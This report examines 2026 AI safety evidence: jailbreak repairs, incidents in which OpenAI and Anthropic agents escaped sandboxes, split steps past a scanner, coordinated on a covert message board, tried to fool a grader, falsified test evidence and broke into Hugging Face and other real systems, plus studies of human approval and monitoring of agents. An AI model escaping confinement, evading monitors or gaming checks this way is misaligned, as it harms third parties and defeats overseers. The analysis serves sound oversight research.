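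Published figures on repair times are less precise than those on attacks. Four private testing firms began work on GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says that by the release on 9 July it had dealt with everything they found, so no repair took more than 36 days. OpenAI's own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, produced a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After repairs, the same attack succeeded on none of them, but AISI expects further testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to the ones it reported, which would again be examples of the nearest unblocked strategy.

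Outside testers cannot always confirm that a jailbreak has been fixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A careful account would therefore distinguish gaps the developer says it has closed from gaps the original attackers have retested.

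A small company can make the same kind of claim without hundreds of volunteers. A hypothetical bank might tell its customers that three outside specialists each spent 40 hours trying to get its chatbot to reveal account details, using only what a customer can see. It could add that two methods worked, that it blocked both within four days, that the specialists tried again and failed, and that the chatbot now refuses one harmless question in 500. A customer could reasonably ask why the bank stopped at 120 hours. The bank should also date the claim and name the version it tested, since an update could bring back an old weakness or introduce a new one.

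## Incident reports: models that got out of test environments in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases in which their models, while working on assigned tasks, reached computers that the developers thought were inaccessible. Unlike in a jailbreak test, nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. Reports like these can establish that an incident happened, and often its circumstances, but seldom how common such incidents are.

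### An hour to get out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry about two months earlier, and a limited number of OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring.

In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It was told to post results only to Slack. But contest entrants are supposed to submit their work publicly on GitHub, and the model followed that rule instead. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, so the model looked for a weakness in the sandbox, found one after about an hour, and posted its entry.

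OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Although only a useful training method got out, nobody could retract it. Six later record-setting entries cite the closed entry, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was testing the model.

OpenAI writes that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox, but later in the same account it writes that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up on the submission. If the earlier models stopped at once, they never searched the sandbox for a way out. If they searched and failed, the sandbox had been tested only by weak searchers, and OpenAI had reason to expect that a more persistent model would get through. On either reading, the lack of earlier escapes depended on the models as much as on the sandbox. Zvi Mowshowitz, who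 comments on AI at the blog thezvi, argues that a model knowingly looking for a way out is a serious warning even if it doesn't find one.

### Why checks on single actions missed the aim

Many controls on AI agents check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and prompt the user about sensitive ones. People get around such rules too. Suppose a company requires approval for any purchase over £1,000, and an employee who wants a £9,000 machine buys it as ten parts at £900 each. Every check works as intended, but the company ends up with a machine nobody approved.

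OpenAI's model did something similar while working on a problem that other systems had already solved. Their answers were private, and the model tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then got past the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. It hid nothing from the user, and wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was working around the scanner. Anyone reading the whole session would have known what it was doing, but the scanner only checked individual actions.

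OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

- Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests.
- They found that models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better.
- They added a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user.
- They made it easier for users to inspect a long session and see where the monitor had stepped in.

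To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of them, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage only because, by luck, it timed out before it ran. In another miss, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

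OpenAI gives no counts for the replay, and the model might not have repeated the same behaviour in every case anyway. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, which is encouraging, but the report covers a short period and a limited group of users.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more serious case. During a test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August.

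The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a specified weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had its own internet connection.

Agents had begun misusing the service in May, during training. One of them needed a file it could not access, so it left a note in the service asking whether other agents had it. Others found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents were using the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the board or understand its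 significance.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the package service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service, and investigators find the unauthorised control. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closes the routes it knows about and rebuilds the service, which also wipes the message board. |
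| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a different route and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posts them to the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
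| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion. |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The 27 June alert is the most striking because staff linked it to the right test 22 days before the alert that led them to stop the test.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But about 47 hours after the service came back online, an agent reached a public website through it. OpenAI had closed the known routes, and the agents had found the nearest unblocked strategy. The repairs also left the research model unchanged. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, so any habits that training had strengthened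 remained after the rebuild deleted the notes.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

### What the agents were looking for

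OpenAI invited outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

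OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI's first account said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face. METR found a less direct motive for the attack on Hugging Face, which grew largely out of a search for clues about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool that check.

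METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have more than one motive. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications closely.

According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. They mistakenly believed that it did check, so their behavior shows how they responded to a safeguard they thought was real. They put their effort into deceiving the grader rather than returning to honest work, which in many cases could not succeed.

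The agents also had written instructions to use only the specified weakness, and a warning that any other method would fail. Many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as permission and carried on, though no person had authorised it to.

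A few agents refused. One saw others breaking into Hugging Face's machines, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent, but an agent that objected to the deception told it not to. METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did.

### A determined search or a leaky sandbox

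"Hyperfocused" fits agents that worked for days and rarely gave up, but it doesn't explain why some agents looked for a way out when most did not. The figures OpenAI published in August are more useful. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

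ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that were never solved. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a flag however an agent had found it, so models may have passed some of these tasks in other ways.

Providing an acceptable way to stop might have helped, as it did for GPT-5 in the contradictory programming tests. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

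Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This could mean that longer reasoning leads agents towards riskier plans, as OpenAI believes. But an agent that runs for longer also has more chances to find the board, even if it is no more inclined to look for it.

Other critics blame the sandbox. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants. Khlaaf calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and says that one connected to a service for downloading packages was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Keirstead, a security specialist, told The Stack that high-security tests normally put a sandbox behind a "hardware data diode", which lets data pass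 in only one direction. Keirstead also thought that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm as soon as an agent got out.

This criticism is hard to answer. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated", but days after OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service, it restarted the tests with the same service attached. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch such holes but can't patch everything "that a creative AI can do". This is a good reason to remove connections instead of patching them, and OpenAI has since removed the package service from these environments.

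The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws, which an ordinary faulty program would not do. After leaving the sandbox, they also got through another company's defences. A bad seal doesn't explain either action.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, objects to the timing of OpenAI's precautions. He thinks the company relied on an assessment of the model made at the start of the test. An agent can gain new abilities during a long task, and these can create new risks, so he thinks staff should ask after each gain whether the task should continue. By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped the run when an agent first reached the internet.

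### Training that rewarded probing

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in old training records. It found that, over part of one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that displayed a particular time, but its interface could not set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained more control than intended, changed the time and received the reward. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original and copied it, and was also rewarded. Broken tasks may therefore have contributed to the intrusion twice, by rewarding agents for probing in training and by giving them a reason to probe again in the test.

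The increase in probing is only a correlation, and other things were changing as the model trained. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

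That comparison supports the training explanation, though a second AI model simulated the outside world, and a normal training run would contain a smaller share of flawed environments. Even so, when Anthropic reviewed its environments in the spring, it flagged problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration in more than 10% of those in use.

Anyone trying to prevent a repeat could cut the connection, remove the impossible tasks or change the training. Only cutting the connection has an effect that doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do, which is also why sealed designs hold up well against search. But it isn't an option for the many agents that need a connection to do their jobs.

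### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products. The run also lacked the usual system prompts and the monitors that read agents' reasoning in much of the company's other work. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence about how well those safeguards work.

OpenAI later built a new test of how readily models compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing OpenAI's simple research prompts with production settings (the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get) could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of the baseline. That is a far bigger effect than METR got in 2025 by asking a model not to cheat.

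The figure is less than 1% of the original rate, not of all runs, and OpenAI did not publish the original rate. If 10% of agents attacked outside systems under research settings, production settings would reduce the number of attackers in a batch of 20,000 agents from 2,000 to fewer than 20. But one agent started the main message board, and one agent found and shared the Hugging Face credentials, so a hundredfold drop in attackers might not reduce the risk of an intrusion a hundredfold, although the remaining agents would presumably be less willing to follow. The comparison may also rest on other models, because OpenAI had locked its own researchers out of the research model after the incident.

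OpenAI tested two other safeguards on records of the incident. The first, a separate model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they execute, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The second was OpenAI's current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

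The second result needs some caution, because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour in hindsight. The monitor ought to catch the incident it was adjusted to recognise, but it may miss a future one that looks different. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on duty let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

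### Anthropic's open connection

Booth reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a case of its own in April, in which a Mythos model in internal use had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when one of its researchers, at lunch in a park, received an email from the model.

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, affecting three organisations, in which a Claude model had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but none of them had to escape, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

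The models had been told to hunt for a flag in a simulated network, and at first they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. They differed in what they did once the evidence pointed the other way:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was a real company, and did not stop in any of them.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. It published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems.
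- **An internal research model**, the newest of the three, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic warns against reading much into this order, since the three models faced different situations.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had good reasons, since the models were given false information about where they were and an ordinary setup check could have found the open connection. By 31 August it was also blaming two faults in the models: reasoning that explained away unwelcome evidence, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Both explanations can be true, because closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, but the newest model stopped even with it open.

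Anthropic now tells outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The original prompt made the mistake that critics attribute to the word "guardrail". It only described a barrier, so when the barrier turned out to be missing, the prompt contained no instruction to stay inside the test environment.

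On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had seen its models' activity extend beyond the intended boundaries. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it exceeded the limits on what it was supposed to do without having to breach a barrier.

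### What investigators could and could not see

METR's investigation is the best outside check on any of these cases, and METR acknowledges its limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that those questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. They also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so OpenAI's account of that has not been independently checked.

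OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, though METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators could not run the research model to see whether it would behave the same way again. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

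METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It saw no sign that these AI readers had lied, but it could not rule that out.

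Agents had also deliberately falsified some of the evidence, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. More careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

METR expanded and revised its findings after OpenAI gave it more data. At first, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR couldn't tell from that sample how many agents had not taken part. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

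OpenAI's account also changed. In July, it wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The August report added that staff had noticed related activity in May and had looked into an alert in June without stopping the run. The July account, though not false, would have left readers with a better opinion of OpenAI's monitoring than the August report.

None of these reports gives a reliable rate. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had launched, so the 1,200 that used the message board can only be compared with "tens of thousands". Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But in two of its three incidents the model had first failed to reach its intended target, so the rate for tests with an unreachable target is probably much higher than the average over all tests.

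Some cases also go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search by Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that nobody had discovered until August. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Companies can also keep quiet about the cases they do find. Booth explains that the laws in California and New York require developers to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face case. One of its employees said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. A rise in published incidents could mean that models are getting out more often, that developers are searching harder, or that developers are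 more willing to disclose what they find.

Deliberate tests, like the crash tests for guardrails, would give better figures. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do something similar before a test begins, by having the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved. If testers published the number of attempts, the time allowed and the number of escapes, other people could compare sandboxes without waiting for an accident.

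## Records of people supervising AI agents

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a 2025 talk at a start-up school in San Francisco, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described programming as a loop in which the AI writes and a person checks. Latent Space reproduces a slide from the talk that reads "Keep AI on tight leash". According to the blogger lennxa, this meant asking for small edits that a person can fully grasp, instead of 1,000 lines at a time, because checking is the slow part.

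This leash is much shorter than the one lawyers propose for regulating companies, but both need a holder who pays attention. Karpathy himself seems to have become less watchful. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, an unsigned summary of a later talk, says he asked newer models for bigger and bigger pieces of code, found nothing wrong with them, and could no longer remember when he had last made a correction. He may have been right to trust those models, but a long run of good results also makes people stop checking.

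### What the usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default the agent asks permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval for everything. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

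Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It adds that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some may have disliked the default setting from the start and only later changed it. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. That group excludes people who tried the agent and gave up. The Decoder gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

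Users accept nearly all the permission prompts they receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

### What an approval rate leaves out

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were good, or that nobody was reading them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses only those 30 and a careless one who refuses 30 at random would both approve 97%, but the careless one would stop about one of the dangerous requests.

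The simplest way to know which requests were dangerous is to plant one. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The swap changed only the prompt's text, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

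The testers were not working on their own code, so mistakes did them no harm, and people guarding their own files would probably do better. But low stakes alone don't explain why refusals fell during a session, since the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for its "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

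The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%, which is well below their overall refusal rate.

The same users were less passive about plans. Anthropic reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user probably has an opinion about that, whereas an approval prompt may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

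### Complacency in the cockpit and elsewhere

Psychologists found this problem in aviation long before there were AI agents. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do a simulated flight task while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the missed faults than those whose system varied in reliability. Volunteers did well with either system when their only job was to watch the gauges.

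People can perform worse with an automated aid than without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight a computer that was supposed to prompt them when something needed a response. When the computer failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59% of the time. Participants without the computer, who watched the instruments themselves, responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

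A person supervising a coding agent is in much the same position as the volunteers who did badly, because the agent is usually right and the person has other work to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they thought well of AI.

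### People reviewing an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on reviewing. The researchers asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

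Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but a targeted check produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

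A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a defect-free task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Reviewing the code is also different from reviewing what the agent does while writing it, because a command can delete a database and leave no trace in the finished program. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70%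 of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third admitted to having grown less careful over time. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

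### How long a full review takes

That complaint is partly about arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour, 6 of them harmful, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to understand each action. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 200 minutes, so more than three people would have to review without a break to keep up.

The reviewer could check a random tenth of the actions, or only those that an automatic filter flags as risky. The filter rows below use error rates from Anthropic's account of auto mode, whose filter has two stages. The cautious first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of risky ones. With the second stage added, the filter flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of risky ones. The miss rates come from just 52 real examples.

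| What the reviewer checks | Actions per hour | Review time per hour | Harmful actions seen, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 200 minutes | 6 |
| A random tenth | 60 | 20 minutes | 0.6 |
| What the cautious filter flags | 56 | 19 minutes | 5.6 |
| What the selective filter flags | 7 | 2.5 minutes | 5.0 |

Random sampling is a poor way to stop a particular harmful action, because the reviewer has only a 47% chance of seeing even one of the six. Over a 40-hour week, though, the sample would contain about 24 harmful actions, enough to estimate roughly how often the agent goes wrong. Sampling can also reveal kinds of harm that the filter wasn't built to recognise.

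Asking a person only about risky actions saves far more time relative to the harm it misses. The selective filter lets one harmful action an hour through with no human check, which could be acceptable if the action overwrites a draft but intolerable if it wipes a customer database. A filter that checks actions one at a time can also miss harm spread over several harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI's scanner did.

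The table counts the harmful actions the reviewer sees, not all of which the reviewer would stop. If the reviewer were no better than Anthropic's testers and recognised 13.6% of harmful actions, they would stop an average of 0.8 of the six in a full review and 0.7 when answering only the selective filter's seven questions. The other 197 minutes of work would stop only about 0.1 more.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment that gives little support for the idea that people judge an agent's actions more carefully when asked about fewer of them. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those asked about only ten,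 including all seven, blocked 53.9%, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each question instead of 8. Some approvals of the seven may have been deliberate, since 88% of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

People in a third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. This group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, the smallest share of any group, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

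### Watching the whole task

Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can step in when they need to. Its figures support this, since users who approve almost every command still reject two in five plans. Someone watching the whole task can also notice that the agent has misunderstood it, which may not be clear from any single command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers gave such misunderstandings as a reason for stepping in, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

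Interruptions may be better at keeping an agent on course than at preventing damage. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

At 600 actions an hour, the agent acts every six seconds, so a reviewer who needs 20 seconds to see that something is wrong is already three actions behind. That matters little if the actions can be undone, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface can't be. At that rate, the agent would take about five irreversible actions an hour, and a person could approve those beforehand and rely on interruption for the rest. But Claude made the 0.8% estimate from limited context, and reversible damage still remains until somebody notices it.

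People reviewing long runs struggle most with noticing errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants had it work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

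These studies are small, and most of the participants' tasks were harmless. A person who notices something must still decide to act. In the Hugging Face case, the staff who traced an early alert to the right test let the test continue. An interruption rate of 9% has the same weakness as an approval rate of 97%, because nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns needed interrupting. Researchers could find out by planting faults in long tasks, having some people approve each action and others watch the whole run, and counting the faults each group stops before they take effect.
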